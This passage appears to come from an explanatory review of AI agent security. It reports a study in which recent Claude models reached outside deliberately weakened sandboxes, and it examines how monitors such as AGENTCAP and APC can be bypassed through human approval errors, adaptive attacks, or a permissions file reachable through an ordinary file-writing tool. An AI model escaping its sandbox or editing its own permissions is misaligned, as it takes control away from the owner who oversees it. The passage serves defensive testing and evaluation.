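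Agents may also use access that nobody meant to give them. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) found in November that recent Claude models reached outside deliberately weakened sandboxes in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier Claude models.

### Approvals that nobody measured

A monitor can work perfectly and still let an attack through if the owner approves it. None of the experiments on DelegateGuard, APC, SEAgent or AGENTCAP measured how often real people approve harmful requests. APC's interactive setting used simulated approvals, which recovered 5.3 percentage points of useful work. This gain shows how much the agents needed approvals, but not how carefully a person would give them.

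Even rare mistakes would matter. Suppose Ana approves one harmful request in a hundred, and each decision is independent. If an attacker can send her a hundred such requests, the chance that she approves at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Her error rate may also rise with the number of requests, as Bucci and colleagues warn.

To measure this, researchers could mix harmful requests into a normal working day and record how often people approve them. They would also need to count refusals of legitimate requests. Ana can protect her permission settings before such a study is done by preventing the assistant from requesting approval to change them.

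### How much a score of zero proves

When AGENTCAP was tested with GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded in 949 attacked cases. If these cases were independent random samples of the attacks an agent will face, the true success rate would be below about 0.32% with 95% confidence. A rate of 0.3% would still give an attacker about a 95% chance of at least one success in a thousand tries.

Even that limit is too optimistic. The 949 cases pair a smaller set of attacks with many user tasks, so they aren't independent. Real attackers can also study a monitor and repeat whatever works, rather than choosing attacks at random. Suresh and Gao leave tests against attackers who adapt to AGENTCAP for future work. Tran-Truong and colleagues did include attacks based on knowledge of the monitor, as did *Bounded Agents*, but each system's designers wrote those attacks.

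A fixed set of attacks is much better at finding gaps than at showing that none exist. When *Bounded Agents* removed one prohibited pair from APC's policy, the rate of successful data theft on InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. The benchmark detected the missing rule because some of its attacks needed that pair. Without those attacks, the rate would have stayed at 0% despite the gap in the policy.

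A claim that an agent can "never" gain a permission needs a proof that covers every allowed action. Tests can then check whether the real system meets the proof's assumptions, but for owner-level control, the published tests cover only some of those assumptions. DelegateGuard blocked subagents with extra permissions, AGENTCAP rejected nine attempts to expand or reuse delegated authority, and APC refused altered session permissions. None of these tests covers a policy file that an agent can reach through an ordinary file-writing tool.

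Ana could test for that with APC's method. For each tool that can write, move or delete files, her software would insert a call aimed at the settings file and check whether the file changed. She should include indirect paths, queued jobs and subagents, and repeat the test whenever she adds a tool. Any change to the file would show that her assistant can take control, even if its language model has never made such a call.
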